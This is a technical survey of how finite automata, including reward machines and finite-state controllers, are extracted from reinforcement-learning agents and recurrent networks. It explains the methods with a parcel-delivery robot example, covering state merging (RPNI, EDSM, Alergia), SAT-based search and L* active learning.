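# Extracting finite automata from reinforcement-learning agents to explain behaviour that depends on history

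## What is history-dependent behaviour, and how can a finite automaton describe it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a numerical reward marks some outcomes as better than others. Trained agents often act on what happened earlier in an episode as well as on what they observe now. This makes their behaviour hard to explain from single moments, because the same observation can lead to different actions. One way to describe such behaviour is with a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads a sequence of symbols. Each state represents a group of histories that the machine treats alike, so someone who can read the automaton can see which parts of the past matter. Researchers build these automata from recorded runs of an agent or from the internal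 memory of the neural network that controls it.

### The Markov property and two ways it fails

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions. At step t the agent is in state sₜ and draws an action aₜ from its policy π(a | s), which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. The environment then returns a new state, drawn from p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and a reward r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The loop repeats until the episode ends. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later rewards.

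Both p and r depend only on the current step, which is the Markov property. Given the present state, earlier history does not improve any prediction, and a policy can ignore it without performing worse.

Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, describe an environment by its dynamics D(o, r | h, a). This is the probability of the next observation o and reward r given the action a and the history h, which is the sequence of all observations, actions and rewards so far. A policy assigns a distribution over actions to every history. A Markov decision process is the special case in which the last observation can replace h. The general case quickly becomes unwieldy because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and most of them appear only a few times in any data set.

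The Markov property often fails because the reward depends on the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that earns a reward for ensuring that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Nothing in the room when the patient takes a pill shows when they took the last one. The paper's formal model is a Markov decision process, except that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states as input. Non-Markovian means dependent on the history, not only on the current observation and action.

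It also fails when observations hide part of the state. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the states still follow Markovian rules but the agent receives only an observation oₜ that depends on the state. Two different states can produce the same observation, so the step from one observation to the next may not be Markovian, and the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen and done.

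### A robot that delivers parcels

An example is a robot in a corridor of five cells, with a shelf of parcels at the left end and an office at the right end. The robot starts at the office carrying nothing and moves one cell left or right at each step. It picks up a parcel when it reaches the shelf and puts it down when it reaches the office. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the office carrying a parcel, and 0 at every other step. Its sensors show which cell it is in but not whether it is carrying a parcel, so the office looks the same either way.

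Whether this is a past-dependent reward or a hidden state depends partly on how the designer defines S. If S contains only the cell, the reward depends on the past; adding the load to S makes the reward Markovian, but the observation then hides part of the state. In both versions, the robot lacks one yes-or-no fact about its own history.

An automaton reads symbols, so a labelling function first has to turn each step into a symbol from a finite alphabet. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2020 definition, the function L takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of propositions that are true of that step. The robot needs only three symbols: p for picking up a parcel, o for reaching the office, and n for neither. A walk to the shelf and back is a trajectory of eight steps, which becomes the trace n n n p n n n o. The robot earns 0 on each of the first seven steps and 1 on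 the last. If it turns round in the middle cell instead, it produces n n n o and earns nothing, although its last step looks the same.

A machine with two states gets both cases right. Each entry below gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | reads p | reads o | reads n |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (empty) | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁ (carrying) | u₁, 0 | u₀, 1 | u₁, 0 |

Suppose now that only the first delivery of the episode earns a reward. The o transition out of u₁ must then lead to a third state, u₂, where the machine stays for the rest of the episode and gives a reward of 0 at every step. Three states are enough, even though two flags for "carrying" and "already rewarded" would have four combinations, because carrying a load doesn't affect future rewards after the first delivery.

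Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines with a nearly identical task, in which an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office. In one version, the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it delivers the coffee without stepping on any decorations. Stepping on one moves the machine to a terminal state, which ends the episode with no reward.

### The machines and their definitions

The literature uses several kinds of machine, which differ mainly in what they output. In the table, Σ is the alphabet, Γ is a finite set of outputs, u₀ or n₀ is the initial state, and δ is the transition function, which maps a state and a symbol to the next state.

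| Machine | Tuple | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automaton | ⟨U, u₀, Σ, δ, F⟩ | accept if the last state is in F, otherwise reject |
| Moore machine | ⟨U, u₀, Σ, Γ, δ, λ⟩ | λ(u), fixed by the current state |
| Mealy machine | ⟨U, u₀, Σ, Γ, δ, λ⟩ | λ(u, σ), fixed by the state and the symbol σ it reads |
| Reward machine | ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ | a reward, given by δᵣ |
| Finite-state controller | ⟨N, n₀, α, η⟩ | an action, drawn from α(n, o) |

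The parcel machine is a Mealy machine because its reward is attached to a transition. A Moore machine for the same task needs three states, because the reward requires a separate "just delivered" state. That state outputs 1 and "empty" outputs 0, but the two otherwise behave identically. The number of states therefore depends on the kind of machine as well as the task, which matters when state counts are used to judge how complicated a task is. Converting between the two kinds is routine. The algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023), for example, learns a Moore machine and then converts it into a reward machine.

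A reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are rewards. In the simple version, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number, as in the parcel table. In the full version of Toro Icarte and colleagues, δᵣ(u) is an ordinary reward function over states and actions, so changing the machine's state changes which reward function applies. F is the set of terminal states, which end the episode, not the set of accepting states as in a deterministic finite automaton.

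Definitions still vary, and *RM-VLM* (2026) attaches the reward only to the pair of states (u, u′), not to the symbol. The parcel machine still works under this definition because only a delivery leads from u₁ to u₀. A task in which two events cause the same move but earn different rewards would need extra states.

In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) show that a reward machine with finitely many reward values can be converted into an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences. They add one rejecting state and have the automaton read pairs of symbol and reward. It accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the original machine would give those rewards for those symbols. In the robot example, reading the pair (o, 1) in u₀ leads to the rejecting state. The conversion lets learning algorithms designed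 for accept-or-reject automata use reward data.

A finite-state controller, by contrast, produces behaviour. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set N of memory nodes with two functions. One maps the current node and observation to a distribution over actions, and the other maps them to a distribution over next nodes. Such a controller is a policy with finite memory, so it can perform worse than the best possible policy, which may need infinite memory in a partially observable environment.

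The controllers of Hudák and colleagues are Mealy-like, so their actions depend on both the node and the observation. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) instead uses Moore machines, in which each state is labelled with one action and observations only move the machine from state to state. A Moore machine with two states, labelled "left" and "right", can describe a competent parcel robot. The symbol p switches it to "right", and o switches it back to "left".

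### When two histories can share a state

The number of states a task needs depends on which histories the automaton must distinguish. Two traces can share a state if every continuation earns the same rewards after both, and otherwise they need separate states. Formally, traces x and y are equivalent when R(xw) = R(yw) for every non-empty continuation w, where R(z) is the reward at the last step of z.

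For the robot, the continuation o yields a reward of 0 after the empty trace and 1 after the trace p, so these traces need separate states. Whether the empty trace and p o, a completed delivery, need separate states depends on which deliveries are rewarded. If every delivery is rewarded, each continuation yields the same rewards after both traces, so the machine returns to u₀. If only the first delivery is rewarded, the last step of the continuation p o yields 1 after the empty trace and 0 after an earlier delivery, so the machine needs a third state.

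John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the result behind this test in the 1950s, for machines that accept or reject strings. A deterministic finite automaton can recognise a set of strings exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states.

Thiébaux and colleagues apply the idea to rewards in a proof about the smallest Markov decision process equivalent to one with non-Markovian rewards. Their classes also require the two histories to end in the same environment state, because the classes form the states of the whole process, not just of its memory. They compare histories only over continuations that the environment allows, which can reduce the number of states. In one of their examples, the reward requires one condition to hold now and another to have held two steps ago. Once the process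 enters a state from which the first condition can never become true, the smallest equivalent process no longer tracks the second.

A Markovian reward needs a machine with only one state, and a reward that sorts histories by a finite list of regular expressions needs finitely many states. But Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that no finite machine can represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count. Xu and colleagues prove that if episodes have a maximum length, a finite machine exists for any reward with finitely many values. However, their construction gives every step of every possible trajectory its own state, so it amounts to a lookup table that reproduces the rewards perfectly without explaining them.

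### Adding the automaton state to the observation

An agent can carry a reward machine along as external memory, updating its state after every step. Formally this means working in a product of environment and automaton, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩. For a simple reward machine the product has these transition probabilities and rewards:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

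r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The environment part moves as before, and the automaton part then updates on the symbol that the move produces. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to an earlier step, so the reward is Markovian over pairs even where it was non-Markovian over S. In the corridor, the step from the fourth cell into the office earns 1 from ⟨cell 4, u₁⟩ and 0 from ⟨cell 4, u₀⟩. The best policy is now to go left in u₀ and right in u₁, which requires no history. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy achieves the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other.

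Adding the automaton's state to the environment's state enlarges the state space. Five cells and two automaton states make at most ten pairs, and the first-delivery task makes at most fifteen. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives each reward condition its own automaton, and each state of the expanded process combines s with the current state of every automaton. Each added condition therefore multiplies the number of possible combinations by the number of states in its automaton.

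### Task, environment and policy

A machine that makes the reward Markovian may still leave the observations unpredictable. Toro Icarte and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a toy environment called the cookie domain. Three rooms open off a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The machine's alphabet includes a symbol for having just eaten a cookie.

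They draw three reward machines for this domain, and all three output the same rewards. One gives a reward when it reads the eating symbol, which predicts the reward correctly but doesn't help the agent find a cookie. Another has three states and supports an optimal policy, in which the agent presses the button, looks in the blue room, and goes on to the green room if the blue one was empty. The largest has four states, for no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. They call this machine perfect, meaning that once the current observation, automaton state and action are given, the rest of the history doesn't change the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

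So an extracted automaton may describe the task's reward, the environment's dynamics or the agent's policy. The test on pairs of histories applies to all three, but what has to match differs. For the reward, every continuation must yield the same rewards after either history. For the dynamics, the probabilities of what comes next must be the same after either history, whatever the agent does. For the policy, the agent must choose its actions in the same way after either history, whatever continuation follows.

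A regular decision process is an environment whose dynamics depend on the history through the state of a finite automaton. Brafman and De Giacomo (2024), in *Regular decision processes*, place these processes between fully and partially observable Markov decision processes. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, write such a process as ⟨Q, q₀, δ, e⟩. Here δ(q, a, o) is the next automaton state, e(q, a) is the distribution over the next observation, and the observation includes the reward.

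Confusion about the policy harms an explanation most. Two parcel robots illustrate this. The first goes left until it has a parcel, then right until it reaches the office, and its two-state Moore machine mirrors the reward machine. The second repeats four steps left and four steps right, whatever it sees. This is an open-loop policy, and its automaton has eight states, one for each time step, with no transition that depends on p or o.

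As long as the shelf is full, the two robots produce identical trajectories, and the two-state reward machine predicts every reward they receive. The machine describes the task correctly but misdescribes the second robot, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the fact represented by u₁. When the shelf is empty, the first robot stays at the left end and keeps trying to go left, while the second walks back to the office with nothing.

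Koul and colleagues extracted Moore machines from networks trained to play Atari games, and found that some of the networks made no meaningful use of memory and others made no meaningful use of observations. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) cites two of those games. The smallest machine for Pong showed that the policy needed no memory, and the one for Bowling was an open-loop policy, like the robot on a timer.

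The trajectories of the two robots are also weak evidence about the task. Neither robot ever arrives at the office without a parcel, so a one-state machine that gives a reward for every o fits the records as well as the correct machine. Murjani and Patel prove a general version of this for environment automata. Their example is a small maze with two actions, "wait" and "run", and two candidate models. In the first model, the environment stores the first cue the agent saw and shows it again when the agent runs. The second model has a single state, and every observation is a coin flip. Both models produce a coin flip after the agent waits. An agent that always waits reaches each of the two states that store a cue with probability one half, but its data do not change the odds between the two models, however many episodes it records. The odds can change only if the agent runs at least once after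 seeing a cue.

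## How do algorithms turn trajectories into an automaton?

Whoever drew the parcel machine already knew the task, but an extraction algorithm has only recorded behaviour or a system it can run. From that, it has to work out how many states there are and where their transitions lead. Passive learning algorithms use a fixed set of traces, while active ones choose sequences, run them on the system and record the outputs. Both kinds decide which histories can share a state by comparing their continuations. No finite record contains every continuation, so the algorithms have to guess the missing ones, and the method of guessing is the main difference between them.

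### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

The main passive method is state merging, which can be worked through by hand on four traces of the parcel robot. These traces omit the symbol n, which never changes the state or produces a reward.

| Trace | Rewards | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| o | 0 | came back to the office with nothing |
| p o | 0, 1 | made a delivery |
| o p o | 0, 0, 1 | came back with nothing, then made a delivery |
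| p p o | 0, 0, 1 | returned to the shelf while carrying a parcel, then delivered it |

A prefix tree has one node for every distinct beginning of a trace. The tree here has eight nodes: the empty trace ε, o, p, op, po, pp, opo and ppo. Each edge carries a symbol and its reward. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes this input-output form of the tree and its implementation in AALpy, an open-source Python library. The tree reproduces every recorded reward, but it predicts nothing about other traces until the algorithm merges nodes.

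A merged node keeps the outgoing edges of both original nodes. If both had an edge for the same symbol, the rewards on those edges must match, or the algorithm rejects the merge. If they match, the nodes those edges lead to must also merge, because the merged node can have only one transition for that symbol. Von Berg and Aichernig call this an implied merge. One implied merge can require another further down the tree, and a conflict at any step cancels the whole attempt.

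Regular positive and negative inference (RPNI), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, tries merges in a fixed order. It colours the root red, meaning that the root is definitely a state of the final automaton. The nodes one step away from a red node are blue, and they are the candidates for merging. RPNI compares a blue node with each red node in turn and makes the first merge that causes no conflict. If every merge fails, the blue node turns red and becomes a new state. Taking shorter prefixes first, and o before p, gives this sequence:

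| Attempted merge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o with ε | p earns 0 after both, so op must merge with p; o earns 1 after both of those, so opo must merge with po | accepted, 5 nodes left |
| p with ε | o earns 1 after p and 0 after ε | refused, p turns red |
| po with ε | no recorded step follows po or opo, so there is nothing to compare | accepted, 4 nodes left |
| pp with ε | o earns 1 after pp and 0 after ε | refused |
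| pp with p | o earns 1 after both, so ppo must merge with ε | accepted, 2 nodes left |

Of the two remaining states, the one containing ε, o, po, opo and ppo is "empty", and the one containing p, op and pp is "carrying". Their transitions and rewards are the same as in the hand-drawn machine.

### What the four traces leave open

No evidence supported merging po with ε. All three deliveries come at the end of a trace, and a node with nothing after it is compatible with every state. The algorithm merged po with ε only because ε came first in the order. The four traces therefore fit equally well with a task that rewards every delivery and a task that rewards only the first.

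The trace popo separates the two tasks. If its rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1, all the merges above still succeed and the automaton still has two states. If they are 0, 1, 0, 0, merging po with ε forces pop to merge with p, which creates a conflict because o has reward 0 after pop but 1 after p. Merging po with p leads to a similar conflict, so po turns red and becomes the automaton's third state.

That three-state automaton is still wrong. The only recorded step after pop is an o that earns 0, and o also earns 0 after ε, so RPNI merges pop with ε. The automaton then wrongly predicts a second reward at the end of poppo. Replacing popo with the longer trace popopo, where again only the first delivery earns a reward, blocks this merge too and produces the correct automaton.

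A characteristic sample is a set of traces from which a given algorithm returns the right automaton, no matter how many other correct traces are added. Every regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) has such a sample for RPNI. Whether an agent's log contains one depends on what the agent did.

### Which merge to make first

RPNI and its relatives are fast. Von Berg and Aichernig learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on a laptop. The weakness of merging in a fixed order is that each merge constrains later ones, so a wrong merge near the root leads to more wrong merges.

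Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) makes the best-supported merge first. Rodney Price invented it for Abbadingo One, a public competition in learning automata from labelled strings. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, define a merge's score as the number of labels that are checked in the merge and found to agree. If rewards serve as the labels, merging o with ε in the parcel tree scores 2, merging pp with p scores 1, and merging po with ε scores 0. EDSM would leave the po merge until last but would still make it, because a score of 0 means no conflict.

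Price roughly calculated how much evidence is enough. Learning a 64-state automaton over two symbols takes at most 65 merges. If each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, a wrong merge passes ten comparisons once in 1,024 times. A run in which every merge passes ten comparisons therefore has a probability of about 0.93 of containing no wrong merges. The competition had three problems of this size, and their best opening merges passed 19, 13 and 5 comparisons. EDSM could solve the first two on its own but needed an added search for the third.

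EDSM's accuracy depends sharply on the amount of data. After the competition, Lang and colleagues generated 100 new random problems of each type. For automata with about 512 states and 60,000 labelled strings, EDSM had a median error of about 0.04%, while an older method that merged in breadth-first order got about 45% of the test strings wrong. With 32,500 strings, both did no better than chance. So EDSM can return a compact automaton that is useless for prediction, and a reader can't tell this from the diagram. Even so, *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still describes EDSM as the state of the art for passive learning of accept-or-reject automata.

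State-merging algorithms can benefit from short traces as well as from more traces. In *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested RPNI, EDSM and a third algorithm, Alergia, on 1,140 languages. Half of the test strings belonged to the language, so guessing would score 50%. Even with 100,000 training strings, average accuracy was only 65.5%, below what neural networks had achieved on the same benchmark. Every training string had at least 20 symbols, and Soubki and Heinz suspected that the characteristic samples needed shorter ones. Adding fewer than 1,000 short strings raised the accuracy of RPNI and EDSM by nearly 15 percentage points.

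Traces from reinforcement learning have an advantage here. A trajectory with a reward at every step has a label for every prefix, including the short ones, whereas each benchmark string had only one label, for the whole string. Prefixes that the agent never produced still have no labels.

An older shortcut, k-tails, compares continuations only up to length k. Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published it in 1972, and the state-merging software described in *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) offers it as a setting. A small k saves time and needs less data, but it can miss a difference that appears later. With the n symbols put back, a robot that turns round in the middle of the corridor produces n n n o and earns 0 on the last step. A robot that has just picked up a parcel produces the same symbols but earns 1. With k = 3, the comparison stops before that last step, so the two starting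 points look the same and can merge, whereas k = 4 keeps them separate.

### Random behaviour

RPNI assumes that the same history always leads to the same output. If the environment or the policy is random, it refuses merges that it should accept, because two visits to the same state can turn out differently. Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, compares frequencies instead. It stores at each node how many traces passed through and how many continued with each symbol. For a given symbol, let f₁ and f₂ be the fractions of visits to two nodes that continued with it, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of visits. Alergia keeps the nodes apart if, for any symbol,

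|f₁ − f₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The test comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The user sets α, and a smaller α means that stronger evidence is needed before two nodes count as different. As in RPNI, the algorithm also tests every pair of nodes that the merge would join further down the tree.

Suppose p comes next on 30% of the visits to one node and on 50% of the visits to another, a difference of 0.20, and α is 0.05. After 100 visits to each node the threshold is 0.27, so Alergia merges them. After 400 visits to each the threshold is 0.14, so Alergia keeps them separate. It stops merging them at 185 visits each. A longer log of an unchanged agent can therefore give an automaton with more states, so the number of states partly reflects the amount of data.

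With little data, the choice of α can determine which automaton Alergia learns. Verwer and Hammerschmidt ran Alergia on 20 traces, each starting with the symbol a and ending with b. The default α of 0.01 produced a single state, and they had to raise α to 0.95 to get the correct three-state automaton. This is because, at the default, two nodes with 20 visits each count as different only if their frequencies differ by more than 73 percentage points, compared with 27 at the higher setting.

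Alergia is least reliable at rarely visited nodes, which make up most of a prefix tree. Verwer and Hammerschmidt point out that such nodes almost always pass the test, so their merges are close to arbitrary and can distort the final automaton. Their software can leave these nodes out. Alergia can also wrongly reject a merge, because one merge can trigger hundreds of implied tests and a few of them fail by chance. The automaton then ends up too large. A likelihood-ratio test avoids this by evaluating the merge as a whole, based on whether the smaller automaton fits the data significantly worse.

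von Berg and Aichernig show what over-merging can cost an explanation. They simulated a car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door, and recorded 200 traces of 10 to 20 steps. A version of Alergia for systems with inputs and outputs merged too much and came out one state short. Adding an EDSM-style score and stricter checks left a single mistake, but the mistake concerned the fault. The automaton had merged the faulty armed state with the working one, which removed information about how to reproduce the failure.

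### The smallest consistent automaton

State merging never reconsiders a merge, so it may miss the smallest automaton that fits the data. An exact search can find it by numbering the nodes of the prefix tree. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (Hosseinkhani and Leucker, 2025) describes the standard approach, which gives each node a number from 1 to k. Two nodes with the same number must not have conflicting outputs, and if both continue with the same symbol, the nodes they lead to must also share a number. A valid numbering exists exactly when some automaton with k states fits the data. A program can translate these conditions into a formula of true-or-false variables and pass it to a SAT solver, a general tool for deciding whether such a formula has a solution. The program starts at k = 1 and raises k until the solver finds a solution.

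For the parcel tree, k = 1 fails because the reward for o is 0 after ε and 1 after p. With k = 2, the solutions describe four different machines. All four reproduce every recorded reward and agree on where p leads, but the data allow o to lead to either state from "empty" and to either state from "carrying". In two of them, a robot that has picked up a single parcel earns a reward every time it visits the office from then on. Myhill and Nerode proved that the smallest automaton for a complete language is unique, but a finite set of traces can have several smallest automata. RPNI found the correct machine because it happened to try ε first.

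Gold also proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the data. Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth that even finding an automaton within a polynomial factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. They also cite Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who showed that predicting an unknown automaton's outputs can be as hard as breaking widely trusted cryptosystems. These are worst-case results, but state merging often does well on random automata.

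Exact search suits small machines and clean data. Umili and Capobianco's *DeepDFA* compared an exact, SAT-based method with a neural network that becomes an automaton through training. The network did better when the target had more than 20 states or when some training strings had the wrong label. Wrong labels are a particular problem for exact methods because the solver has to reproduce them, and may add states to do so.

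### Why rewards and actions are needed as labels

RPNI, EDSM and the SAT search all need negative examples, which are strings the automaton should reject. Without them, a one-state automaton that accepts every string fits any set of accepted strings. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can succeed on every regular language from positive examples alone. In his setting, a learner receives an endless list of strings from an unknown language, guesses the language after each string, and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language.

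The proof constructs a sequence of examples for which the learner never settles on an answer. It repeats the string p until the learner outputs the language containing only p. The learner must eventually do this, because that language is regular and there may be no other examples. The proof then adds pp until the learner outputs the language containing p and pp, then adds ppp, and so on, so the learner keeps changing its answer forever. The full sequence presents another regular language, the set of all strings of one or more p's, which the learner therefore fails to identify.

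Verwer and Hammerschmidt note that software logs usually record what a program did but not what it could never do. Trajectories provide both kinds of information as long as each step has an output that depends only on the history. When a robot returns to the office with nothing and earns 0, its trajectory gives an example of a history followed by (o, 0). Because the reward is deterministic, it also gives a counterexample, since (o, 1) cannot follow that history. Xu and colleagues use pairs of this kind to convert reward machines into accept-or-reject automata. When the aim is to describe a policy, the output is the action. If the policy is deterministic, an agent that goes left after some history cannot go right after the same history.

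With a random policy, seeing one action doesn't rule out the others, so Alergia relies on frequencies instead. It assumes that the traces are random draws from the system. Soubki and Heinz report that, under this assumption, Alergia converges with probability one on the correct automaton if the system is a deterministic automaton with probabilities on its transitions. This doesn't contradict Gold, whose proof requires an adversary to choose the order of the examples.

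### Choosing the experiments: L*

The parcel log was ambiguous because it lacked certain sequences, such as the robot returning to the office straight after a delivery. An active learner can query the system on such missing sequences. Angluin (1987) introduced the best-known method, L*, in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. L* relies on a teacher, which is any source that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner supplies a sequence and the teacher returns the system's output on it. The name comes from automata that accept or reject strings, where the output indicates whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the automaton and the system give different outputs.

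L* records the answers to its queries in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a suffix, and each cell is the system's output after the prefix followed by the suffix. L* treats two prefixes with identical rows as the same state until a new column shows different outputs for them. The suffixes therefore serve as the continuations in the Myhill–Nerode test, and L* looks for a short list of them that can tell every pair of states apart.

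On the task that rewards only the first delivery, the table begins with the row ε and the columns o and p. L* also fills in rows for o and p, the one-symbol extensions of ε, to find where the transitions from ε lead. The row for o matches the row for ε, but the row for p differs because po earns 1. L* therefore makes p a second state and adds rows for its extensions, po and pp. The row for po matches the row for ε, and the row for pp matches the row for p. Every extension now matches a known state, a condition called closedness, so L* can propose an automaton. This automaton has two states and rewards every delivery.

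The teacher answers with the counterexample popo, which earns 0 on its last step where the proposed machine predicts 1. Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), explains an efficient way to use a counterexample, which Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire devised. A binary search finds the point where the proposed machine goes wrong, and the rest of the sequence becomes a new column. Here that suffix is po. It separates the prefix po from ε, so po becomes a third state, and the table closes again after two more rows:

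| Prefix | o | p | po | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | state "empty" |
| p | 1 | 0 | 1 | state "carrying" |
| po | 0 | 0 | 0 | state "already paid" |
| o | 0 | 0 | 1 | same as ε |
| pp | 1 | 0 | 1 | same as p |
| poo | 0 | 0 | 0 | same as po |
| pop | 0 | 0 | 0 | same as po |

Each cell gives the reward on the last step. The automaton in this table is correct. RPNI made a mistake after popo because its data recorded only one step after pop, an o that earned 0, and o also earns 0 after ε. L* fills the row for pop by running popo, popp and poppo, and the reward on the last step of poppo distinguishes pop from ε.

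For n states, k symbols and a longest counterexample of length m, L* with the Rivest–Schapire step needs a manageable number of queries, on the order of kn² + n log m in the worst case, not counting the search for counterexamples. This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, which concern a learner that has only a fixed set of data.

### Who can answer the queries

A neural network can answer membership queries directly, because its output for the queried sequence is the answer. For a policy, that output is an action. But the network also gives outputs for observation sequences that its environment could never produce, and L* may add states to describe them. The resulting automaton can then be more complicated than the agent's behaviour in practice.

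Sequences are harder to test in an environment, because symbols such as p and o are events that the agent has to make happen. To find out what follows the sequence ppo, an agent has to start a new episode, reach the shelf twice and then walk to the office. Some sequences may be impossible, and in a random environment one attempt isn't enough. Muškardin developed a version of L* for random systems that uses statistical tests to decide whether two traces lead to the same state.

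Time is another constraint. Muškardin reports that AALpy can learn a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about a second, but learning a three-state model of a real network protocol took about 260 seconds. Almost all of the difference comes from waiting for the real system to respond.

A learner can use recorded data instead of a live system if it tolerates approximate answers. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends L* to look up its answers in a set of robot demonstrations. Exact matches between sequences are rare in such data, so the method trains a recurrent network to summarise each history as a vector and treats histories with similar vectors as the same state. The method needs no new experiments, but it has the same limits as passive learning because the demonstrations contain only what the demonstrator did.

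Equivalence queries are the harder part. Muškardin explains that no procedure can confirm that an automaton matches a black box of unknown size, because the two could agree on every sequence of length n and still differ on one of length n + 1. The W-method can settle the question if the number of states has a known upper limit. It follows each transition of the proposed automaton with every possible sequence up to a length equal to the limit minus the number of states found so far, then adds suffixes that tell the known states apart. The number of test sequences rises exponentially with that length. Checking the two-state parcel machine, which has three symbols, against a limit of 12 states would take about 531,000 test sequences.

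Most users run random tests and accept a weaker guarantee, known as probably approximately correct learning. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares this with learning from equivalence queries. If a proposed automaton is wrong on more than 1% of sequences, the chance that it passes N independent random tests is below 0.99^N, which is just under 5% for 299 tests. The guarantee covers only sequences drawn the way the tests were, so the automaton may still be wrong in a rare situation that matters. Other test generators first steer the system into each known state and then try random continuations from there, which finds more of the hidden differences but gives no formal guarantee.

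### Extraction from recurrent networks

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) were, as far as they knew, the first to use a trained network as the teacher for L*. Their recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time, updated an internal vector after each symbol, and accepted or rejected the string at the end. They answered membership queries by running the network. Their main contribution was a replacement for the equivalence query.

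They built a second, cruder automaton by dividing the space of internal vectors into regions, starting with just one, and treating each region as a state. Their program then explored this automaton and the one L* had proposed side by side. Wherever the two disagreed on a string, it ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample. If the cruder automaton was wrong, the program split one of its regions and started the comparison again. The process ended when the two automata agreed or time ran out.

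Every counterexample found in this way is a string on which the network differs from the proposed automaton, so each state in the final automaton is there because of some actual input. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network. In one run the search stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that described its network poorly.

The method was fast and accurate on networks that had learned a simple language well. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. For 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages, the extracted automaton was identical to the one that had generated the training data. An earlier method, which divided each dimension of the internal vector into two equal intervals in advance, often produced more than 60,000 states on similar networks and had not finished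 after 1,000 seconds.

Balanced parentheses were a harder test, because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. For one network, the automaton reached depth 8 within the 400-second time limit. When random tests replaced the comparison, it reached only depth 2, because random strings almost never contain deep, balanced nesting. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

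The method failed completely on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, although the network had scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Before running out of time, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. Within a few seconds, however, the search had found "25.net", which the network wrongly accepted as an email address.

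## What do automata learned from rewards reveal about a task?

An agent in training receives a reward at every step, usually 0, so it produces the labelled traces that automaton-learning algorithms need. Since 2019, several research groups have learned automata during training and let the agent use them immediately as memory. Their main aim was faster training, with a readable description of the task as a second benefit. The automata show which sequences of events earned a reward in the situations the agent reached. They often include steps that the task doesn't require, and they describe the agent itself only under further conditions.

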